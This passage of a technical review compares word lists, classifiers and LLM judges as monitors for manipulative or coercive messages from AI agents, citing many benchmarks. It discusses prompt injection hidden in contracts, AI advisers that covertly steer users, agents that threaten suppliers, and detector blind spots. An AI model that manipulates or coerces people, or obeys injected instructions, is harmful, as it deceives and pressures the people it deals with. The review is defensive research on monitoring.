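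Mistral defines 11 categories. "Violence and Threats" covers threats of physical violence, but not threats to a payment, a job or a reputation. "Hate and Discrimination" includes persistent bullying, but only when it is based on characteristics such as race or religion. The "Criminal" category, for content that describes or promotes illegal activities, might catch blackmail, although Mistral does not mention it. No category covers guilt trips, false urgency or lawful pressure.

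Mistral's customers can also attach ready-made guardrails to an agent, but these check only the text going into the model. An operator who wants to check the agent's drafts has to send them to the moderation service separately.

Similarly, the standard hazard list for Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, runs from violent crimes to elections but has no category for manipulation or coercion, though "non-violent crimes" could include some forms of extortion. Operators can supply a custom list in the prompt, but Pitis and colleagues point out that this is still a short set of categories rather than a policy with many detailed rules.

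These gaps are partly the providers' choice. PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind Luo's tests, includes mental manipulation among its 19 harm categories, so labelled examples exist. A developer could train a classifier on them, but operators using the standard services would still get no manipulation score.

### Models that read a policy at run time

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for operators whose rules do not fit a standard list. Anyone can download it in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Both models take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a conclusion, so an operator could write a policy on threats to withhold payment and use it the same day. OpenAI also offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, but the initial set includes none on manipulation or coercion.

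In OpenAI's main test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled a text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. These figures look low partly because of the scoring. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right about 47% of the time.

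OpenAI also reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only when both are. Both models scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022 and just under 80% on ToxicChat, a set of messages from people to a chatbot, labelled for toxicity and attempts to bypass the chatbot's safety rules. Neither result measures how well the models recognise a polite threat written by an agent.

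#### CourtGuard

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) divides the same job between several LLM roles. A search program first finds the passages in the policy documents that are most similar to the text under review. One agent then argues that the text is unsafe and another defends it, normally for two rounds. A judge then scores the text from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe.

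Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard and other detectors on eight datasets of 50 to 450 examples each. The table shows averages across the eight.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard, using gpt-oss-20b | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| WildGuard, a fine-tuned safety model | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b with a single judging prompt | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

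CourtGuard's lead over WildGuard is small, so these results do not show that a debate is much more accurate than a good fine-tuned model. Three people labelled a separate set of replies to attack prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and CourtGuard both had an accuracy of about 0.92 on that set.

CourtGuard's clearer advantage is that it can take on a new task. Given Wikipedia's rules on vandalism in place of its safety policy, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which also reads a policy, got 90 as well, and the ordinary gpt-oss-20b got 86.

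Most of the eight datasets contain dangerous or illegal requests, attempts to bypass safety training, toxic chat, or harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some of the 180 examples sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the eight, may have involved manipulation, but the published averages do not separate these from the rest. The results therefore provide little evidence about manipulation and almost none about coercion.

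#### Policies with many rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a model the harder task of finding every rule that a conversation breaks. The 1,000 conversations cover ten domains, including fraud, discrimination, defamation and privacy, but none of the domains is devoted to manipulation or coercion. At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites everything in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of safety.

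| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model found exactly the right set of broken rules, usually five to seven. An operator who only needs to know whether to hold a message could accept a less complete answer. The improvement from checking one rule at a time still matters, and it is very large for exceptions, but the test also involved gathering the relevant parts of the policy for each rule, which an operator would have to do too.

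Zhang and colleagues also found that judges, like keyword filters, sometimes react to local keywords without accounting for who made a claim or whether the speaker accepted it. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it.

### Context, labels and delay

All these detectors are limited by their input. Giving an LLM judge the supplier's account record along with the message helps only if the policy includes a question that the judge can answer from the record. Pitis and colleagues advise asking specific questions that a human auditor could answer from the same material, instead of asking broadly whether a reply complies with all the relevant regulations.

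For the purchasing agent, a suitable question might be "Does the message avoid making an overdue payment depend on a new concession?" If the VFM doesn't have the due date, it should answer "not applicable", which it uses both for questions that do not apply and for questions it cannot answer from the text. An operator can ignore the questions that do not apply, but may need to send the unanswerable ones to a person. If the program treats every "not applicable" as a pass, it will send the threat.

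#### Unfamiliar text and disputed labels

A detector's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. In the tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 0.96 on one dataset and 0.50 on another. The datasets differ in subject and in their mix of harmful and harmless examples, and the easier one contained only successful attacks. An operator still could not have predicted the second result from the first. A classifier trained on chatbot replies may be equally unreliable on supplier emails, which often mention deadlines, penalties and withheld payments.

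Human annotators also disagree about the correct label. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.786 among the three annotators who labelled the attack replies for CourtGuard, 0.596 for manipulation in film dialogues, and 0.39 for threats in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. The tasks differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but pressure seems harder to label than the harms in most safety benchmarks.

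A classifier trained on disputed labels learns one group's judgement, and any detector tested against wrong labels is marked wrong for correct answers. For example, CourtGuard reports that a reply in one benchmark recommended cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes but was labelled safe, although the policy used for the test prohibited presenting false information as fact.

Learned detectors can also be deceived by text written to mislead them.

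#### The price of a second opinion

Fine-tuned classifiers are usually fast and need little computing power. A judge that reasons through a policy is slower and needs more, and CourtGuard's standard debate takes at least five model calls per text. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing in some of its recent launches. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so the extra computing does not always lead to a better decision.

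Delays add up when several agents work together. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) report in *CAIR* that checking every LLM call could triple a group of agents' response time. They ranked agents by their influence on the final output and applied toxicity checks only to the top half. Compared with checking every agent, this cut response time by about 28% but also lowered the share of non-toxic outputs by about 5%. Skipping checks could be riskier for coercion, because an agent with little influence on the final report may still threaten a reviewer.

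The number of rules matters less if the detector can reuse its work. On one data-centre graphics processor, the VFM checked 1,000 criteria against about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) in 1.81 seconds. That may be quick enough for an agent that sends emails, but users of a live chat would notice the delay. Someone still has to write the criteria, and Pitis and colleagues leave to future work a general method for turning regulations and company rules into reliable questions.

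## Keyword filters and learned detectors tested on the same text

Luo's tests on DialogGuard provide the most direct comparison of a keyword filter with learned detectors on manipulation. They compared a word list for each harm, an entailment model and several arrangements of LLM judges. On manipulation, the word list missed six in seven manipulative replies but raised no false alarms. The learned detectors found almost all the manipulative replies but also flagged a large share of the harmless ones.

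### The DialogGuard experiment

The replies came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of about 250,000 instructions with a reply to each. Language models, mostly from the LLaMA family, wrote the replies. People labelled each one safe or unsafe and marked the kinds of harm it contained. For each of five harms, Luo reports drawing 200 replies with that label and 200 safe ones, all in English and each answering a single prompt.

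GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Plus and a DeepSeek model each served as the LLM judge. The table shows the results for manipulation, with ranges across the three models. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 14.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Entailment model | 97.8% | 53.0% | 72% |
| Single judge | 95–100% | 60.7–69.9% | 41–64% |
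| Judge corrected by a second judge | 94–99% | 65.1–73.4% | 34–53% |
| Majority of ten verdicts | 95–99% | 60.7–69.7% | 42–64% |
| Debate between two models | 99–100% | 52.6–58.5% | 71–90% |

Adding a second judge reduced the false alarms somewhat and barely lowered recall. Asking the same judge ten times made little difference, probably because a judge that tends to label a particular reply "manipulative" will do so most of the time. The debate did worst on harmless replies, flagging 90% of them with Qwen-Plus.

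The judges' instructions may explain some of these false alarms. A judge scored each reply 0, 1 or 2, and the definition of a 1 for manipulation includes "persuasive techniques" and "emotional appeals" as well as guilt-tripping. If a score of 1 was enough for a flag, a judge following its instructions would also flag honest persuasion, such as "Please see a doctor about this, your family would want you to." An operator could write a narrower definition, but the experiment did not test one.

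### The other four harms

The lexicon had its lowest recall on manipulation, as expected, since few words are specific to manipulation. Its results on the other four harms are harder to explain.

| Harm | Lexicon recall | Lexicon precision | Single judge recall | Single judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 49.5% | 86.4% | 70–82% | 81.2–90.0% |
| Psychological harm | 33.3% | 91.7% | 99–100% | 64.5–68.3% |
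| Discrimination | 25.2% | 90.3% | 97–99% | 64.2–83.1% |
| Insults | 18.6% | 91.3% | 91–99% | 66.0–74.6% |

The word list found fewer than one in five insults, although a word list ought to do well on them. The list itself may be part of the reason. Luo reports results for all five harms but describes how the lexicons were made only for privacy, manipulation and discrimination, so it is unclear what the insult list contained.

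Two rows of the published results may also be swapped. The lexicon's figures imply that its test set had 113 insulting replies and 99 psychologically harmful ones, while the entailment model's figures imply the reverse. If the lexicon's rows are the swapped ones, it still caught only 33.3% of the insulting replies. These results therefore only weakly support the view that word lists handle insults well, although they do support the view that manipulation is harder.

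The lexicon found the most privacy violations but lost its advantage in precision. The DeepSeek judge had the same precision, 86.4%, and found 70% of the violations. Some of the lexicon's errors may come from topic words in its privacy list, such as "phishing".

### Small samples and uneven sets

The lexicon's perfect precision on manipulation is based on very few flags. Its published accuracy of 61% is too high for an evenly balanced set, where a detector with 14.3% recall and no false alarms would have an accuracy of about 57%. The figures for both the lexicon and the entailment model fit a set of 91 manipulative and 109 harmless replies, in which case the lexicon would have flagged 13 replies, all correctly.

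At the 95% confidence level, the lexicon's precision could be as low as about 79%, even though all 13 of its flags were correct. Its false positive rate could be as high as 2.7%, although it flagged none of the 109 harmless replies. Its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

The judges' figures fit a different set, with equal numbers of manipulative and harmless replies, so the lexicon and the judges seem to have been tested on different samples from the same dataset. This can't explain a gap in recall of more than 80 percentage points, but it makes small differences between the detectors meaningless.

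The choice of texts also helped both the lexicon and the judges. Luo refined the lexicon after reading samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, so its phrases suit these replies better than they would suit an agent's emails. The harmless examples were replies that people had labelled safe overall, so a judge could score well by recognising harm in general rather than manipulation. To show whether a judge can recognise manipulation specifically, the test would also need replies that are harmful in other ways.

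### A good ranking with a poor threshold

The entailment model was 59.5% accurate, slightly less than the lexicon. But its AUC, the chance that a manipulative reply scores higher than a harmless one, was 0.919, compared with 0.782 to 0.825 for the single judges. This comparison is slightly unfair to the judges because they have only three possible scores, which produces many ties, and each tie counts as half a success.

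Luo used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every harm, and a rough calculation suggests how much a better one might have helped. Suppose the scores of manipulative and harmless replies follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.919. The operator could then choose between these settings:

| Harmless replies flagged | Manipulative replies found |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 76% |
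| 2% | about 47% |
| 1% | about 36% |

The real scores may not follow such curves, and an operator would have to choose the threshold using labelled messages outside the test set. Still, the lexicon found only 14% of the manipulative replies, and its actual false positive rate could be around 2%. If the estimate is roughly right, a properly adjusted entailment model would find about three times as much manipulation with a similar number of false alarms. Part of the lexicon's advantage therefore comes from the setting Luo chose for the entailment model.

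### What the results imply at a base rate of 1%

About half the replies in the judges' test were manipulative, whereas most companies would hope that very few of their agent's messages are. GPT-4o mini as a single judge had 100% recall and 67.6% precision. Given 100 manipulative and 100 harmless replies, it would flag 100 ÷ 0.676 ≈ 148, including 48 of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate was about 48%.

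Now suppose that an agent sends 10,000 messages and that 100 of them are manipulative. The judge finds all 100 but also flags 48% of the 9,900 harmless messages, which is 4,752. Its precision is:

100 ÷ (100 + 4,752) ≈ 2.1%

The same calculation for the other detectors gives these results.

| Detector | Manipulative messages found, out of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 9,900 | Precision |
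|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 14 | 0, but possibly up to about 270 | 100%, but possibly as low as 5% |
| GPT-4o mini as a single judge | 100 | 4,752 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek judge corrected by a second judge | 94 | 3,366 | 2.7% |
| Entailment model at a threshold of 0.5 | 98 | about 7,200 | 1.3% |

Blocking every message that GPT-4o mini flagged would stop almost half of the agent's traffic. The lexicon would let through nearly all the ordinary messages, but also 86 manipulative ones. GPT-4o mini would catch those 86 but wrongly block about 4,750 more messages than the lexicon. It would therefore be the better choice only if missing a manipulative message did more than about 55 times as much harm as blocking an ordinary one.

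#### Would a judge flag so many ordinary messages?

The calculation assumes that a judge would flag routine business messages at the same rate as the harmless replies in the test. The rate for business messages is probably lower, since replies in a safety dataset are likely to be more borderline than an email about delivery dates.

MentalManip, a dataset of film dialogues by Wang and colleagues, offers a rough check on false positive rates. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all the annotators considered harmless, or 35%. But the team had already picked out these dialogues as suspicious. When the same model searched the wider collection of film scripts, about 34% of its flags were correct. If 3% of all the dialogues were manipulative and the model found 68% of those, as it did in a later test, a precision of 34% would imply a false positive rate of only about 4%.

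The 3% is a guess, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. If 1% of messages were harmful, a judge that caught all of them but also flagged 4% of the harmless ones would have a precision of only about 20%. To reach 50% precision, it could flag no more than about 1% of the harmless messages.

### Web pages counted by word list and by classifier

Word lists and classifiers can also disagree about toxicity, as an older comparison on much larger collections shows. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) looked for toxic documents in ten collections of AI training text, including C4. Depending on the collection, a learned classifier flagged 1% to 16.5% of the documents, while a taxonomy of toxic words flagged 0.01% to 16.6%.

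The upper ends of the two ranges are almost the same, but the lower ends differ by a factor of 100. The classifier flagged at least 1% of documents in every collection, including the one where the taxonomy flagged only 0.01%. Which method was closer to the truth cannot be determined from the counts alone. Even where the totals are similar, the two methods may have flagged different documents.

C4 is an awkward dataset for comparing keyword filters with learned detectors because its creators had already filtered it with a word list. Another word-based count would probably be low even if a lot of subtler abuse remained.

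The team did check its patterns for personal data, by reading 100 matches from each collection. On C4, 92% of the matches for phone numbers were real phone numbers, compared with 100% on S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and 7% on LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. The captions presumably contain more long strings of digits that aren't phone numbers. A pattern's precision on one kind of text can therefore be a very poor guide to its precision on another, even for something as regular as a phone number.

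### Five patterns against eleven classifiers on contracts

A more recent test covers a different harm but poses a similar problem, because the harmful text is formal and contains no abuse. Companies use AI systems to review contracts written by the other party, and that party could add a sentence to influence the AI. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) compared five regular expressions with eleven guards, which are small classifiers trained to detect such instructions.

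The team measured false alarms on 683 commercial contracts from its own collection and 510 from CUAD, a public one. To measure recall, it inserted nine unauthorised instructions into 60 contracts from each collection. The table shows the patterns and three of the stronger guards.

| Detector | Clean contracts flagged (own collection) | Clean contracts flagged (CUAD) | Instructions found (own collection) | Instructions found (CUAD) |
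|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regular expressions | 0.29% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |

The table reports the guards' false alarms at their default threshold, but their recall at a separate threshold that allows a 1% false positive rate. For PIGuard and Horizon Labs, this second threshold is stricter, so they look worse in the table than they would if both figures came from the same threshold. At the default they would find at least as many instructions, and at the stricter threshold they would raise fewer false alarms. No guard tested was better than the regular expressions on both recall and false alarms. Two of the eleven guards, deepset and DistilBERT, flagged more than 90% of the company's contracts and every contract in CUAD.

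Length contributes to these false alarms, as it does with word lists. The test split each contract into chunks, usually of 512 tokens, and flagged the whole contract if any chunk scored above the threshold. A guard that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean chunks would flag about a third of clean contracts with 40 chunks each.

The patterns were poor detectors. They caught two of the nine instructions every time they appeared and always missed the other seven, for a recall of 22.2%. Their false alarm rate was low partly because ordinary contracts rarely contain the wording the patterns match.

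#### Language models with a specific question

Heimann and colleagues also gave the contracts to two general language models and told them to consider whom a sentence addresses and what effect it would have. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts and always ranked an altered contract above its original, with an AUC of 1.000 on both collections. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had AUCs of 0.982 and 0.969, but flagged 1.67% of the clean contracts in one collection and 5% in the other.

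These percentages are from samples of 60 contracts, not the full collections. The zero for Opus is therefore less certain than the figures for the regular expressions, and is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

The test also included a harmless instruction addressed to an AI system. Haiku flagged it in about 80% or more of cases, whereas Opus did not treat it as an attack. Opus, the stronger model, could apparently take the instruction's purpose into account, while Haiku reacted to the fact that it addressed an AI.

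LLM judges therefore do not always raise a high rate of false alarms. However, the contract question is much more specific than DialogGuard's question about manipulation. People can usually agree on whether a sentence tells an AI reviewer to leave something out, but often disagree about whether a message puts unfair pressure on someone.

### Manipulation in conversations between people

Learned detectors have had more trouble with manipulation in ordinary dialogue. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested several models on 583 film dialogues from MentalManip. A detector that flagged every dialogue would have been 69% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo was 65.7% accurate with no examples in its prompt and 72.4% accurate with three.

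#### Why toxicity data did not help

Developers already have large collections of text labelled for toxicity, so it would be convenient if a model trained on them could also recognise manipulation. Wang and colleagues tried this with five datasets of hate speech, offensive remarks and similar language. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small model often used for classification, and the larger Llama-2-13B on each dataset, then tested them on the film dialogues.

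| Training data | RoBERTa-base accuracy | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five toxicity datasets, one at a time | 31.2–67.4% | 69.1–70.0% |
| MentalManip | 76.6% | 76.8% |

After training on toxicity data, RoBERTa-base was always less accurate than a detector that flags everything. In the worst case, after training on comments from the Fox News website, it detected none of the manipulative dialogues. Llama-2-13B matched the flag-everything detector because it also flagged nearly everything, with a recall above 99%. Only training on labelled manipulation gave a clear improvement.

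Confusing toxicity with manipulation also causes false alarms. Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to label a dialogue manipulative when it contained profanity but no manipulation. An operator therefore has little reason to expect a good toxicity classifier to protect against manipulation, and it may even flag messages that aren't manipulative.

#### Newer models and real conversations

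These models are now several generations old, and film dialogue differs from the way most people talk. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*. They tested models from 2025 on ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues they built from transcripts of unscripted web videos. They also used MentalManip and LegalCon, a set of 1,038 courtroom exchanges. From ReaMent, they used only the dialogues on which all three annotators agreed, and 70.4% of these were manipulative.

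| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | GPT-5 Chat | 72.9% | 96.0% | 72.6% | 69% |
| ReaMent | GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% | 94.5% | 70.9% | 70% |
| ReaMent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 71.0% | 62.7% | 70% |
| ReaMent | Phi-3.5-Mini, trained by the team | 89.5% | 83.1% | 81.2% | 70% |
| LegalCon | GPT-5 Chat | 93.5% | 45.7% | 64.9% | 61% |

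GPT-5 Chat had high recall on ReaMent, but it also flagged more than four fifths of the harmless dialogues, so it was barely more accurate than flagging everything. On the courtroom exchanges, it missed more than half of the manipulation but flagged only about 5% of the harmless exchanges. An operator who tested it only on everyday conversation would greatly overestimate its false alarms on court transcripts and greatly underestimate its misses.

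The best result on ReaMent came from Phi-3.5-Mini, a much smaller model. Gao and colleagues used a larger model to write additional training dialogues and explanations of the correct labels. They then trained Phi-3.5-Mini in stages, starting with the explanations and ending with plain yes-or-no answers. The trained model flagged 23% of harmless dialogues, far fewer than GPT-5 Chat, but at a base rate of 1% its precision would still be only about 3.5%. The training and test dialogues came from the same sources, so the model might do less well on an agent's business messages.

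Disagreement among annotators limits what any of these detectors can achieve. Gao's annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on the full dataset, compared with 0.596 for the film dialogues. Keeping only the unanimous cases makes the test cleaner but removes the borderline messages that would cause an operator the most trouble.

#### Naming the technique

An operator may want to know what kind of manipulation a message contains, for example to explain a flag to a reviewer. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which of 11 techniques, such as shaming or feigned innocence, a conversation contained. The test used MultiManip, a set of 220 group conversations from the television competition *Survivor*.

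GPT-4o was 27% accurate when asked directly and 42% accurate with a two-step prompt, in which it first listed what each person said and did and then inferred their attitudes. Even then, its precision was 31% and its recall 20%. The published F1 score of 37% is higher than that precision and recall should allow, so small differences between the prompts deserve little weight. The five annotators also found the task difficult, and their agreement was 0.429.

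### Inferring an AI system's tactics from its replies

The film, video and television dialogues are all between people. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested threats between agents) studied manipulation by an AI system in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They built DISARM, a chat interface that warns users when an AI adviser is steering them towards a hidden goal. The interface marks each manipulative reply, names the tactic and explains how it may be affecting the reader.

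The team first considered labelling the replies with a classifier that would infer the tactics from the conversation text. In a pilot, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and an LLM classifier labelled the same replies. Chance-corrected agreement between the two researchers was between 0.352 and 0.486. The classifier's agreement with them was between 0.010 and 0.106, hardly better than chance. The team judged this approach unreliable and dropped it.

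The researchers' modest agreement on labels suggests that a better model would not solve the whole problem, because it is unclear which labels the model should reproduce. But the pilot was small and tested only one classifier, so it cannot establish that the task is impossible. Naming a tactic is also harder than deciding whether to hold a message.

DISARM instead took its labels from the manipulative agent's own plan. Before writing each reply, the agent had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the interface displayed that choice as a warning. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards the agent's goal 78% less than those who did not.

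The experiment therefore measured the benefit of warnings based on the agent's plan, not of warnings that a detector could produce from the text. A company that runs its own agent may be able to record such a plan, but the agent won't necessarily write down a tactic that nobody told it to choose. Someone who receives a message from another party's agent normally has only the message.

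## Where word lists still work, and how they combine with models

A word list works best when the harm can't happen without particular words. An agent can't swear at a customer without a swear word, and a computer won't delete a folder without a command to do so. Lists have also done well at detecting violence in agents' descriptions of their own actions. For subtler harms, an operator can pair a list with an LLM judge, but how much harm the pair can catch depends on which text each one checks.

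### Violent actions in a crime simulation

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs criminal roles in a text simulation with guards and police. The 40 tasks included theft, robbery and kidnapping, and each model attempted each task three times, for 960 runs in total. The team wanted to know how often a model used more force than its task required. A theft requires no force, while a robbery allows threats but not killing.

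A keyword classifier rated each action for force against people and damage to property. It also recorded whether the agent took something or incited a crowd. It gave each action the level of its most serious keyword. The lists included outcomes such as "death" as well as violent verbs, so the classifier could recognise a killing from its result. It ignored a keyword if the surrounding text showed that the act was negated, only planned, only spoken, or done by someone outside the agent's team.

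To check the classifier, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label 1,198 turns. They then read all 390 turns that the classifier flagged.

| What the classifier looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Force against people | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Damage to property | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Taking property | 99.0% | 92.9% |
| Inciting disorder | 96.9% | 88.6% |
| All four, counted by turn | 94.2% | 90.6% |
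| All four, counted by run | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Recall is probably higher when measured by run because a violent run often contains several violent actions, so the classifier can miss one and still rate the run correctly. The precision figures are fairly reliable, since people read every flagged turn. The recall figures depend more on the LLM's labels, because nobody checked the unflagged turns by hand. A violent act that neither the LLM nor the keywords detected would not count as a miss.

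The results also come from text that mentions crime unusually often. The classifier flagged about a third of the turns and, judging from the figures, wrongly flagged roughly 3% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of turns were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 24%. An office agent would mention weapons and explosions less often than a simulated robber, so the classifier's false positive rate might well be lower on its output.

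The simulation suits a word list because the harms are physical and each action is a short description with a verb and often a target. Another model judged whether each action was feasible, including whether its method was concrete, so vague descriptions were of little use. The classifier also measured the runs without blocking anything, so the models had no reason to avoid its keywords.

The force list includes "threaten", "blackmail" and "coerce", but these words would catch very few threats in an agent's messages. An agent in the simulation writes that it threatens a guard, while the purchasing agent in the supplier example writes only the message itself and never calls it a threat. A company could ask its agent to state the purpose of each message in a separate field and run a word list on that field, but the agent might describe the threat as a payment reminder.

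### Dangerous commands in tool calls

Exact matching suits commands to a computer even better. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a voice assistant that runs on the user's own computer. An LLM turns a spoken request into a plan of tool calls, such as opening an application and typing into it. Before anything runs, a short program checks the request and every text parameter in the plan against a denylist of forbidden strings, and rejects the whole plan if it finds a match.

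The denylist has about thirty patterns, including `rm -rf`, which deletes files, `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's powers, and `regedit`, which opens the Windows settings database. A computer will not run a paraphrase of `sudo`, whereas a person can still understand a paraphrased threat. A denylist can miss commands that have the same effect as those it lists, but a developer can look up many of them in a manual.

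Some of Sinha's patterns are ordinary words and will cause the usual false alarms. For example, the denylist includes "password", so the assistant would presumably refuse to search for advice on choosing a strong password.

Sinha considers the denylist the weaker half of the safety check and relies more on an allowlist of eleven tools, none of which gives the LLM direct access to a command line. An allowlist excludes every tool the developer did not add, so the developer does not have to anticipate every dangerous command, as a denylist requires. Neither list covers harm done with permitted tools. The assistant can type text into an open window, so it could write a threatening email without matching any pattern.

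The evidence for AnovaX is thin. Sinha tried 13 kinds of request five times each. Only one kind was dangerous, a request to delete a folder, and the assistant refused it. Sinha did not measure how often the denylist misses a dangerous plan or rejects a harmless one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, measured both kinds of error for a larger set of rules. AgentTrust checks an agent's commands, database queries and similar actions before they run. It can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for a person to review, or block it.

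Yang distinguishes threats that can be identified by a fixed string, such as a command that erases a disk, from threats that depend on intent. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may use the same command to read a stored password, so a rule that checks only the command's text cannot tell them apart. The supplier message posed the same problem.

The test used 630 actions of the kinds the 170 rules were written for, and 189 from a new collection in which about half the cases depended on intent. A second person labelled the new collection without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82. The table shows how often each method gave exactly the right verdict.

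| Method | Familiar actions | Unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 95.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 76.2% | 83.6% |
| Rules plus a judge that can only make the verdict stricter | up to 98.3% | about 78% |

On familiar actions, the rules did better than any single judge. On unfamiliar actions, they missed 53% of the dangerous ones, compared with 6% on familiar actions, and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones, compared with 2%. The results on familiar actions may be slightly too favorable, because Yang scored those actions with a patched version of the rules.

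Yang then wrote extra rules for cloud systems, using separate development examples, to test whether the original set was too small. Accuracy on the unfamiliar actions rose from 48% to 56%. Yang argues that more rules cannot help where the danger depends on intent. Accuracy did not change in three of the five categories labelled this way, but it rose by 12 and 13 percentage points in the other two. Extra rules can therefore sometimes help in these categories, although Opus still did far better than the rules in all five.

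#### What the judge costs

An earlier paper on the first version, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), reports that checking an action with rules alone typically takes a few milliseconds. For the newer version, Yang measures overhead only as the share of actions that go to the judge. In a simulation with 45,000 actions, that share fell from 50% to 44% as the system turned some of the judge's decisions into new rules.

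This avoids about one judge call in eight. Yang expects a larger reduction in real traffic, where more actions are plainly harmless, but has not tested this and does not report the judge's price or delay. Some of the accuracy gain came from a memory of past cases, which requires a second call because a case is added only if two judges agree on it.

### Two ways to combine a list with a judge

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 manipulative messages and a lexicon detects 14.3% of them, the same rate as in Luo's DialogGuard test. The operator also has an LLM judge and can combine it with the lexicon in different ways.

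| Arrangement | Manipulative messages the judge reads | Most the system can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads only the list's matches | 143 | 143 |
| The list blocks its matches and the judge reads everything else | 857 | 1,000 |

If the judge reads only the list's matches, even a perfect judge can't raise recall above 14.3%, because the 857 messages the list misses go out unread. If the list blocks its matches and the judge reads the rest, the judge can catch those 857 too, though an imperfect judge may miss some.

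Sending only matches to the judge makes sense for a broad list that catches most harmful messages but raises too many false alarms. For example, the lexicon that included the word "report" flagged 110 of 1,000 messages, only 12 of them harmful. A judge could clear many of the 98 false alarms while checking only 11% of the messages. The 8 harmful messages that the lexicon missed would still go out.

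Having the judge read everything else costs more and adds the judge's false alarms to the list's. The added false alarms could be a serious problem when filtering for manipulation, since the judges in Luo's test flagged a large share of the harmless replies. The first version of AgentTrust had a milder form of this problem. When Yang sent every action the rules had not blocked to a judge and kept the more severe verdict, the false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and accuracy fell to 88.0%.

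The newer version accepts a stricter verdict only if the judge's stated confidence exceeds a threshold that Yang sets by hand for each model. With Sonnet as the judge, the share of dangerous familiar actions that got through fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%.

On unfamiliar actions, however, the same combination did worse than the judge alone. The rules now raised many false alarms, and the judge could make a verdict stricter but could not overturn them. A list that blocks messages before the judge reads them has the same weakness, so it should contain only entries with very few harmless uses. An operator could send matches on more ambiguous entries to the judge instead.

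#### Overlapping mistakes

Calculating the recall of the whole system from the recall of its parts requires an assumption about how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose the judge alone finds 950 of the 1,000 manipulative messages. If the list and the judge made their mistakes independently, the list would miss 85.7% of the judge's 50 misses, or about 43, and overall recall would be 95.7%.

Their mistakes are probably not independent. A message that contains "you don't have a choice" is easy for the list, but it is also one of the easier ones for a judge. The messages that the judge misses are likely to be the subtle ones, which seldom contain a listed phrase. The correct calculation is:

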